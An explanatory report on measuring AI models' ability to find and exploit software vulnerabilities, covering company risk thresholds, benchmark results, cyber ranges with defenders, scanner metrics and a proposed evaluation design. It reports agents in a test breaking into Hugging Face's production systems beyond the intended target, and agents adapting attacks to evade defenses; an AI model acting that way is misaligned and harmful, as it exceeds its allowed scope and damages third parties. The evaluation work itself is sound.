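Two of these frameworks have been changing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and provides for risk reports with external review. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, however, OpenAI applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra.

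Target difficulty matters most in OpenAI's thresholds, where the difference between High and Critical depends partly on whether targets are "reasonably hardened" or "hardened". Google DeepMind's wording concerns the harm that could result and doesn't mention how well protected the target is. Anthropic's older wording refers to difficulty only indirectly, through words such as "sophisticated".

### What counts as hardened

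OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated Astra Critical. It doesn't define "hardened", but the company's tests give some idea of what the word means. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical after tests on Firefox and Chromium, in which the model found bugs and built parts of an exploit but never a complete one. Both browsers are very mature targets. The same skill might have produced working attacks on easier software, so the choice of target helped to determine the rating.

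Astra succeeded where Sol had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox and run its own code. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

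Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, a term it doesn't define either. OpenAI's account indicates that Astra can break into hardened systems, while Irregular's suggests that it probably can't. Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and its highest reasoning setting, and the targets may have differed.

OpenAI's threshold also requires success against "many" systems, but the system card describes only two of the company's own targets in any detail. Irregular's tests add others, including a widely used database and a mobile phone. Whether these count depends, again, on what "hardened" means.

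Meta's definition is easier to test because it measures difficulty by the time human experts need. But experts now use AI too, so a flaw that once took a month to find may take a day, and the threshold then excludes it. The AI company Magic instead measures how much the model changes the cost. One of its conditions is that the model makes finding new zero-days at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. If the expert searches the same code with and without the model, the target's maturity affects both costs, though not necessarily equally.

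### Tests in which a flaw is certain to exist

Much of the evidence about cyber capabilities comes from tests with a known solution. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the participant has to retrieve a secret string (the flag) that the organizers have hidden in a system that has a way in. In a reproduction task, the participant gets a known vulnerability and has to trigger it.

Every task in such tests contains a flaw, so the base rate is 100%. False alarms usually aren't penalized, so an agent can try a hundred wrong ideas and still get full marks if the next one is right. That is a reasonable model of an attacker with a private copy of the target. But the tests leave out most of the search through sound code, and their results can't be used to estimate how many false reports a maintainer would receive from the same agent.

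Four common tests ask for different things:

- **CyberGym** gives the agent a description of a known flaw and the vulnerable code, and asks for an input that triggers the flaw.

- **CVE-Bench** asks the agent to exploit known vulnerabilities in isolated copies of real applications.

- **ExploitBench** uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The agent also gets the patch for each flaw, which shows what was wrong. It earns credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own.

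- **ExploitGym** supplies an input that triggers the flaw, and the agent has to turn it into an attack that runs code on the target. Partial progress earns nothing.

The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on these tests and three others. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) provides Sol's mid-2026 scores on the four common tests. The ranges include Sol's later scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

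| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 93% | |
| CyberGym | 84% | |
| ExploitBench | 70% to 79% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 25% to 35% | 42% |
| FrontierCyber (real systems, no planted flaws) | 15% | 38% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39% |
| Sandbox Bench (software like that in OpenAI's own systems) | 5% | 45% |

Sol looks like an expert or a beginner depending on the test. A journalist could truthfully report that it exploits 93% of known vulnerabilities or that it breaks into 15% of real systems.

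OpenAI's results for Astra don't include CyberGym, and the company has retired CVE-Bench because models were scoring close to the maximum. CyberGym also seems to have little room left to separate the best models. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

In OpenAI's November figures, GPT-6 Cyber had the highest ExploitGym score at 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5%, but GPT-5.6 Cyber probably wasn't a worse model. OpenAI has since switched to a version of the test that keeps the agent offline and stops it from installing extra software, so scores from different dates may not be comparable.

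Even the ranking of models can depend on the task. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) lists early ExploitGym results in which Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

### Old flaws, new flaws and unintended routes

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench partly reflects memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the V8 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to run its code. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. On that version, Astra scored 39% and Sol scored 5.5%.

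Memory may not explain the whole drop. The newer scores appear to count only attacks that ran code, while the original scores also include partial progress. Newer versions of V8 may also have better defenses. Astra's lead over Sol is more informative than the drop because both models were tested on the same flaws. That lead was much larger on the new flaws. Astra also used two zero-days that nobody had put in the test.

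FrontierCyber comes closer to a real attack because Irregular gives the model a current product and a goal, with no planted flaw. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have missed a flaw or there may have been none within reach. Irregular groups the tasks by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
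| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The human experts' predictions of difficulty didn't match the models' results. Sol did about equally well on Easy and Hard tasks, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard tasks than of the Medium ones. Expert judgment may therefore be a poor guide to which targets are hard for a model. Only seven tasks were Elite, so a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%.

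Test scores can also miss dangerous behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing the goal of the test. OpenAI now counts an attack only if it exploits the intended flaw in the intended target. Under that rule, the break-in would have earned no points, even though it did more harm than anything the test was designed to measure.

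Most of these scores describe models without the safeguards that ordinary users face. The public version of Astra refuses to write exploits at all. A high score therefore shows what the model could do for someone who had trusted access, stole it or got around its refusals.

### Networks with and without defenders

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to carry out a multi-step attack, such as getting into one computer, stealing passwords and moving on to others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a range called The Last Ones, which has a 32-step attack. Siddik cites a finding from the institute's broader tests that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 10% to 50% in two years.

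Real networks also have people and software watching for intruders. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, argue that existing tests, including The Last Ones, don't sufficiently measure whether an agent can keep going against such defenses. They built eight networks with 156 computers, some of which have no flaws. Some networks include antivirus software, decoy systems that reveal an intruder, or an operator who watches for suspicious behavior and reacts to it.

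GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems the researchers tested, completing 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks. In a separate set of 15 web applications, where it started with only an address, it exploited 16.1% of the known vulnerabilities. When the researchers gave it details such as the location and type of each flaw, it exploited 33.0%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding where to attack, a step that reproduction tasks leave out.

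Agents often set off decoys and left warning signs, but some altered their attacks to get past defenses. Agents also found vulnerabilities that weren't on the researchers' list, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. A score based only on listed flaws would not count these.

In Irregular's ten multi-stage attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for the newer Astra. But in its separate evasion tests, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, even though Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. Results from undefended ranges may therefore overstate how much more dangerous Astra is to a well-monitored network. The evasion scores matter less for attacks on software that anyone can download, because the attacker can prepare those in private.

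### Weighing missed flaws against false alarms

A single score for a scanner has to settle how much a missed flaw matters compared with a false alarm. The common F1 score treats precision and sensitivity as equally important. Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, argue that this is wrong for security, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, while the defender has to find them all. They propose the F3 score, which gives sensitivity nine times the weight of precision:

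F3 = (10 × precision × sensitivity) ÷ (9 × precision + sensitivity)

Choosing between F1 and F3 scores can reverse the ranking of two scanners. A scanner with 30% precision and 90% sensitivity has an F1 score of 0.45 and an F3 score of 0.75. One with 90% precision and 40% sensitivity has an F1 score of 0.55 and an F3 score of 0.42.

The choice of metric also determined which tool came first in Pellew and Raza's comparison, which covered 676 vulnerabilities in deliberately insecure Python applications. Their company's scanner, Kolega.Dev, came first on F3 with 73.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 51.7, but Sonnet led on F1 by 60.9 to 52.4. Pellew and Raza disclose their interest in Kolega.Dev and have published their data, so others can rank the tools differently.

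The two scores are enough to work out roughly what each scanner reported:

| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Real flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 39% | 81% | 547 | 866 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 50% | 337 | 93 |

Kolega.Dev found 210 more flaws but also raised 773 more false alarms, or fewer than four for each extra flaw. Most security teams would probably accept that, since one serious flaw can be far worse than a few hours of checking.

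People stop using a scanner that is wrong too often, as Coverity's customers did when about 30% of its reports were false. Pellew and Raza call that limit a usability concern, not a security one, but it affects security because a report can't help fix flaws if nobody reads it. If a team had time to check only 430 findings, it could check everything Sonnet reported and confirm 337 flaws. A random 430 of Kolega.Dev's findings would contain only about 167, so using Kolega.Dev would leave more flaws in the code despite its higher sensitivity.

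The objection is stronger when the target is mature. In code with one-hundredth as many flaws, the same two scanners would differ by about two real flaws, but still by 773 false alarms if the number of false alarms stayed the same. Each extra flaw found would then come with about 370 extra false alarms. A maintainer who spent four hours checking each alarm would need nearly 1,500 hours. An attacker with an automatic test that costs $1 per alarm could discard them all for $370.

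## Designing a capability test that accounts for target difficulty

An evaluator can separate a system's skill from the difficulty of the code by choosing targets with a known history, planting flaws in known places, and running other systems on the same code. Evaluators already use fixed versions of vulnerable code, planted flaws, unpublished tasks, equal budgets and statistical intervals. Three parts of the procedure below are proposals, not established practice: grouping targets by how thoroughly people have searched them, planting the same kinds of flaw in every group, and the report form.

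### 1. State the claim

A testable claim about a model's ability to find vulnerabilities names the targets, the budget, the amount of human help and what counts as success, because no result could contradict a claim as vague as "the model is good at finding vulnerabilities". For example, an evaluator might claim that in at least 30% of heavily searched C programs, a model given $500 of computing per program and no human help finds a vulnerability that the maintainers accept.

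Company thresholds are rarely that specific. Another of Magic's conditions, listed by Jackson and colleagues, comes close. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of computing, has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. It specifies the attacker, the time and the budget, but not what counts as a substantial chance or how well defended the infrastructure is.

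Evaluators should write the claim down before they see any results, because otherwise they can pick whichever measure favors their system. They also need to decide how to treat refusals. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find and repair flaws planted in real projects, and counted a refusal as a failure. That suits a claim about what ordinary customers can do with a model, but it understates what someone could do after getting around the refusals.

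### 2. Group the targets by prior scrutiny

For each target, the evaluator records:

- how long people have fuzzed it, and how much of the code the fuzzers reached
- the date, length and scope of each outside audit
- which AI tools have scanned it, and whether the maintainers fixed what they found
- how many vulnerabilities people confirmed in the past year, per 100,000 lines
- how much of the code is new since the last major search

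The evaluator then groups the targets by how heavily they have already been searched. A heavily searched program might have had years of continuous fuzzing, two audits and an AI scan whose findings the maintainers have fixed, while a lightly searched one might have had none of these. Each group should contain a similar mix of languages and program sizes, or the comparison will also reflect those differences.

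The discovery rate is the least reliable of these records, because few discoveries can mean that little is left or that nobody has looked.

Grouping targets by difficulty goes wrong when the evaluator uses the tested systems' own results to decide which targets are hard. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well 12 language models reviewed 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules of chip-design code. The 22 pairs that at least half of the models got wrong became a "hard" set. Mean accuracy was 86% on all the pairs and 67% on the hard ones, but some drop was inevitable because the same models' mistakes had determined which pairs counted as hard. Mahmud therefore recommends the hard set only for testing future models.

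### 3. Add controls

A test can use the fixed version of code with a known flaw as a control, as PrimeVul's pairs do. Liu and Böhme's tool explained 39 known flaws but reported the same flaw in the fixed version in six cases, leaving 33 correct pairs. A finding in the fixed version is certain to be wrong only if it repeats the original one, since that version may contain other flaws.

An evaluator who plants flaws knows how many there are, and so can measure the model's sensitivity, the share of them it finds. The evaluator should plant the same kinds of flaw in every group, including the heavily searched one, since earlier searches had no chance to remove them. If a model finds planted flaws equally often in every group but finds few real flaws in heavily searched code, that code probably contains few flaws the model can find. If the model also misses the planted flaws there, its failure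 to find real ones is only weak evidence that the code has few.

Planted flaws are often too easy to find. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers on 16 modified programs, using more than 83 years of processor time. The fuzzers found 828 of the 978 planted flaws but none of the 50 known real ones. The planted flaws tended to lie close to the path a program takes with ordinary input.

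Language models also miss real mistakes more often than planted ones. In Mahmud's test, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real mistakes by AI code generators (5.6%), but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs (1.8%). The false-alarm rate on the correct versions was almost the same.

Each way of planting flaws has a cost:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic edits | Cheap and plentiful | Simple patterns that tools can learn to spot |
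| Edits by a language model | Cheap and varied | Sudden changes of style that may give them away |
| Old flaws put back into new versions | Real mistakes | Only some still fit, and models may remember them |
| New flaws written by experts | Harder to recognize or remember | Expensive |

*Beyond Single Bugs* warns about changes of style, and *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) warns about the limited choice of old flaws. Expert-written flaws are probably best for a small test. The evaluator should always report planted and real flaws separately.

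The answer key also needs checking. Of the 150 planted flaws that the fuzzers missed, 96 were in one program where the planting method hadn't established that anyone could trigger them. Mahmud removed six pairs in which the "faulty" module was equivalent to the correct one, and these had accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

The opposite error is to assume that the code contains only the flaws in the answer key. Liu and Böhme checked their tool's first finding for each of the 50 functions. Only 23 matched the known flaw, but 14 of the other 27 were also real flaws. Precision was therefore 74%, though scoring against the answer key alone would have given 46%.

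### 4. Run other systems on the same code

Running an older model, a fuzzer and a static analyzer on the same target provides a baseline. If the fuzzer finds the same flaws as the new model, the result is weak evidence of a new capability. Every system should search a fresh copy of the same commit (saved version) with the same documentation, and that copy should not include fixes prompted by another system in the test. The curl comparison between AISLE and its rivals did not meet this last condition.

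Equal budgets can mean equal money, time, tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) or attempts, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. In CWE-bench, an attempt cost $1.85 on average with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With one attempt per task, Opus succeeded on 67% of tasks and DeepSeek on 58%. With four attempts per task, which cost $0.16, DeepSeek succeeded at least once on 74% of tasks. DeepSeek is therefore better value for anyone who can tell which attempt worked.

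The evaluator also has to confirm that each system ran. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, seven teams entered autonomous systems that searched open-source projects containing 63 mostly handmade flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, concluded that system stability accounted for most of the gap in scores. Even the winning system silently failed on every challenge based on one Java program. Without the system's logs, an evaluator could have mistaken that failure for a lack of skill or for evidence that the code was secure.

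### 5. Hide the source from the judges

A judge who expects a famous new model to be right may accept a doubtful finding. To prevent this, the evaluator removes the systems' names, rewrites all findings in one format and shuffles them. The evaluator also mixes in findings about planted flaws and fixed versions of the code to measure how often the judges are wrong. Maintainers will recognize their own code, but they don't need to know which system made a finding.

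The judges should assess every finding or a random sample, since any other selection brings back verification bias. They should also check whether each explanation identifies the real defect. Mahmud had AI judges examine the explanations for 1,309 correct verdicts of "buggy". The judges weren't told which model had given each verdict. Two judges from different companies assessed each explanation, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation labeled false. In 94% of cases, the model had identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, flagging 74% of the faulty modules but explaining only 41% correctly.

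All three of Mahmud's judges were also among the 12 models tested, so they may have shared some of the reviewers' misconceptions. Liu and Böhme used a judge from a different company than the model under test and checked every match by hand.

### 6. Report yield against budget

The total number of tasks a model solves depends on when the evaluator stops the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose by about the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget, so a low limit makes progress look smaller than it is.

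The evaluator should plot the number of distinct real flaws found against the money spent, separately for each system and group. If the line is still rising at the end, the total is only a lower bound on what the system can find. AISI also recommends reporting every limit on tokens, turns, time and cost, but not all organizations do.

Confidence intervals should treat each program as a unit, because findings in the same program are often right or wrong together. Repeated runs on the same code aren't independent tests. When Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each module, all five agreed 93% to 94% of the time. Fifty runs on ten programs therefore provide much less evidence than one run on each of 50 programs.

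### Difficulty scales and the Rasch model

Three groups give only a coarse measure of difficulty. The Rasch model, developed for educational tests, places systems and tasks on a single scale:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It would succeed at 88% of tasks two units easier and 12% of tasks two units harder. Two equally capable systems can therefore score 88% and 12% if one is tested on easier tasks than the other.

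Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted this model to 11 agents and 250 tasks. On a task of median difficulty, the four leading agents had a predicted success rate of 77% and the weakest five had 42%. The other rows of the table follow from the formula.

| Task | Leading four agents | Weakest five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two units easier than the median | 96% | 84% |
| Median | 77% | 42% |
| Two units harder than the median | 31% | 9% |

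The gap in ability is the same in every row, but the gap in scores is 12 points on the easy tasks and 35 on the median ones. A test made up of easy tasks can make very different systems look similar.

Calibrating a task's difficulty requires results from several systems, including some that succeed and some that fail. Twenty of the CWE-bench tasks were not solved by any agent, so the data can't establish how hard they are. Difficulty has no natural zero, so a new set of tasks must include some old ones to put both sets on the same scale. Each task must also contain a flaw, since an agent that fails on a live project may have had nothing to find.

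A dozen systems may be enough to estimate difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used 12 models to estimate difficulty on benchmarks that mostly tested mathematics and programming, and the estimates stayed stable when any one model was left out.

The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong systems from weak ones equally well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on eight benchmarks of behavior such as refusing harmful requests, and found evidence against it on all eight. A more flexible model gives each task its own discrimination, a number for how sharply it separates systems, but this number is hard to estimate from few systems. The researchers split their models into two halves and picked the 25 tasks with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other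 half, those tasks kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Applying statistical limits to extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

The Rasch model also assumes a single underlying ability. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. Finding vulnerabilities may also involve several abilities. In CWE-bench, different agents led on different types of weakness, though some of this variation could be chance, because each type had only 17 to 40 tasks and the four best agents were within three points of each other overall. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result for every task, which would let others check both assumptions.

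### Human solving time

Many evaluators measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. They fit a curve of the model's success rate against that time, usually on a logarithmic scale, and report the task length at which the success rate falls to 50% or 80%. Peters (2025) did this with five cybersecurity benchmarks in *extending cyber task horizons*. Lyptus Research later did the same with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

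AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when limited to 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks could no longer measure the upper limit of that model's ability.

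Measuring difficulty by how long people take has the advantage of not depending on the systems under test, but people and AI systems find different things hard. *AIRTBench* (2025) gave models security puzzles that people had already attempted. One puzzle had taken people 41.6 hours on average, while the models that solved it needed between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. Some human averages exceeded 2,000 hours, which must include time spent away from the puzzle. Irregular's experts also predicted difficulty poorly in its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

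In their test of citation checkers, Kim and colleagues say that their difficulty levels rank the effort a person needs, not the difficulty for a language model. Security evaluators could make the same distinction and publish the time a person needs for each task next to a difficulty estimated from the AI systems' results. Tasks on which the two measures disagree strongly would show where human experience poorly predicts what a model can attack.

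### What silence proves

Suppose a system finds nothing in ten targets. If its true success rate on such targets is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 26%, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than 26%. A quick approximation of this upper limit is three divided by the number of targets, which here gives 30%. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

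| Targets without a success | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation only for samples larger than 30. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), works for any number of targets, and replacing 0.05 changes the confidence level. For ten targets, using 0.10 gives a limit of 21% at 90% confidence, and using 0.01 gives 37% at 99%.

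The targets must be independent and comparable. Ten failed runs on curl put an upper bound on the success rate per run on curl, but they count as only one target in a claim about heavily searched programs. The bound also applies only to the evaluator's budget and set-up.

Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. Planted flaws help answer that question for software. If there is a 50% chance that a program contains one flaw of a certain type, and a model that finds 75% of such flaws reports nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls to 20%. But if the planted flaws were easier to find than real ones, and the model finds only 30% of real ones, the chance is still 41%.

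### A worked study with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to test the claim that a newer model finds vulnerabilities in more heavily searched C programs than an older model does on the same budget. The evaluator chooses 30 programs, ten in each of three groups, and plants two flaws in each. Each model searches the same commit of each program ten times, with the same budget per run. Judges assess every distinct finding without knowing its source. The first four rows leave out the planted flaws.

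| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly searched | 70 of 100 real (70%) | 80 of 100 real (80%) |
| Moderately searched | 16 of 40 real (40%) | 30 of 60 real (50%) |
| Heavily searched | 1 of 10 real (10%) | 28 of 140 real (20%) |
| All findings pooled | 87 of 150 real (58%) | 138 of 300 real (46%) |
| Planted flaws found | 31 of 60 (52%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |

The pooled row makes the older model look more precise, although the newer one is more precise in every group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Nearly half of the newer model's findings come from heavily searched programs, where correct findings are rare for both models. The older model reported almost nothing there, so its pooled figure mostly reflects the easy programs.

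Giving each group equal weight corrects this. Precision is then 40% for the older model and 50% for the newer one. The 95% interval for the ten-point difference runs from about 0 to 20 points, and would probably be wider if it accounted for the fact that findings within the same program tend to be similar. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that the newer model is more precise. Equal weighting is a choice, and a company that mostly uses lightly searched software should give that group more weight.

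The original claim concerns only the heavily searched programs. The newer model found real vulnerabilities in seven of the ten (95% interval 40% to 89%), and the older model in one (2% to 40%). That supports the claim, though ten programs are too few to say how large the difference is.

Of the 20 flaws planted in each of the three groups, the newer model found 16, 15 and 15, and the older model found 11, 10 and 10. Both models searched the mature code about as well as the rest, so the drop in real findings there probably reflects the flaws that were left. When given fixed versions of 30 known flaws, the newer model wrongly repeated the old finding in three and the older model in nine, which is consistent with the precision figures.

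In the heavily searched group, the newer model had found 6 of its 28 real flaws after one run per program and 13 after three. Its total was still rising at the tenth run, so more runs would probably have found more. A static analyzer found no real flaws in the same ten programs, but that result alone doesn't rule out a success rate of up to 26% on such programs.

### A one-page report form

Medicine has two widely used checklists for studies of diagnostic tests. STARD lists what researchers should report, including how they chose patients, how they performed the test and what happened to every participant. QUADAS-2 helps reviewers look for bias in the choice of patients, the test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study. In the proposed form below, the second column adapts STARD and the third adapts QUADAS-2.

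| Item | What to report | Bias check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Exact wording and date | Did anyone change it after seeing results? |
| Targets | Commit, language, size and method of selection | Did anyone choose targets because of how a tested system had performed on them? |
| Prior scrutiny | Fuzzing, audits, AI scans and recent discoveries | Did the evaluator assign the groups before the test? |
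| Controls | Planted flaws, fixed versions and who made them | Could a system recognize or remember them? |
| Systems | Model version, harness, prompts, tools and refusals | Did all systems start from the same state? |
| Budget | Money, tokens, time, runs and failed runs | Did one system get more attempts or better tuning? |
| Judges | Identity, standard used and rate of agreement | Did they know which system made each finding? |
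| Flow | Candidates, duplicates, findings judged and findings accepted | Did they judge all findings or a random sample? |
| Results | Precision, planted flaws found and yield by budget, for each group | Do the intervals allow for findings that cluster in one program? |
| Interests | Who paid for the test and who built the systems | Could someone have withheld a bad result? |

Most published claims would leave several rows empty. Those results may still be correct, but the empty rows show which explanations readers can't rule out.

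### Objections

Such a test is expensive, mostly because judges must be paid to check the findings. Checking the invented study's 450 findings at four hours each would take 1,800 hours, or $135,000 at $75 an hour. Its 600 model runs would cost about $6,000 at $10 each, the average AISI paid for runs of up to 50 million tokens. Judging a random sample of at most 50 findings per model and group would cut the checking to 250 findings and 1,000 hours. The interval for the newer model's precision on heavily searched code would then widen from 14%–27% to about 11%–33%, which is still useful. Planted flaws cost little to score because the evaluator can test for them automatically.

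Evaluators can't publish unpatched flaws, so outsiders can't check the most important results right away. But evaluators can immediately publish the completed form and the counts for each group, along with a code that later proves what each finding was, as Anthropic does in its ledger. They can release the details once a patch is available. The test also creates work for maintainers, so evaluators should ask for their consent and offer to pay for the checking.

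Models may remember known flaws from their training data, as Astra did on ExploitBench, and *OpenAnt* (2026) warns of the same problem with older security benchmarks. CWE-bench therefore keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private, and its checks reject each project's published fix for its original flaw. Scores on the public and private tasks differed by 2.7 points on average. The public tasks were newly released, so that gap probably reflects differences between the tasks. If later models do much better on the public tasks alone, memory would be the likely reason. Kim and colleagues put unique markers in their test data, so if a model reproduces one, it has memorized the data.

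Targets also become less useful for testing over time, because maintainers fix the flaws and descriptions of them end up in training data. Saving a copy of the old commit solves only the first problem. To address the second, an evaluator could save 20 programs per group at the start, pick ten at random for the first test and keep the other ten secret for the next. Running one of the original models again in the second test would help compare the two sets of results. Other people will keep finding flaws in the reserved programs, so the evaluator should check which flaws have become public before crediting a new model with discovering them.
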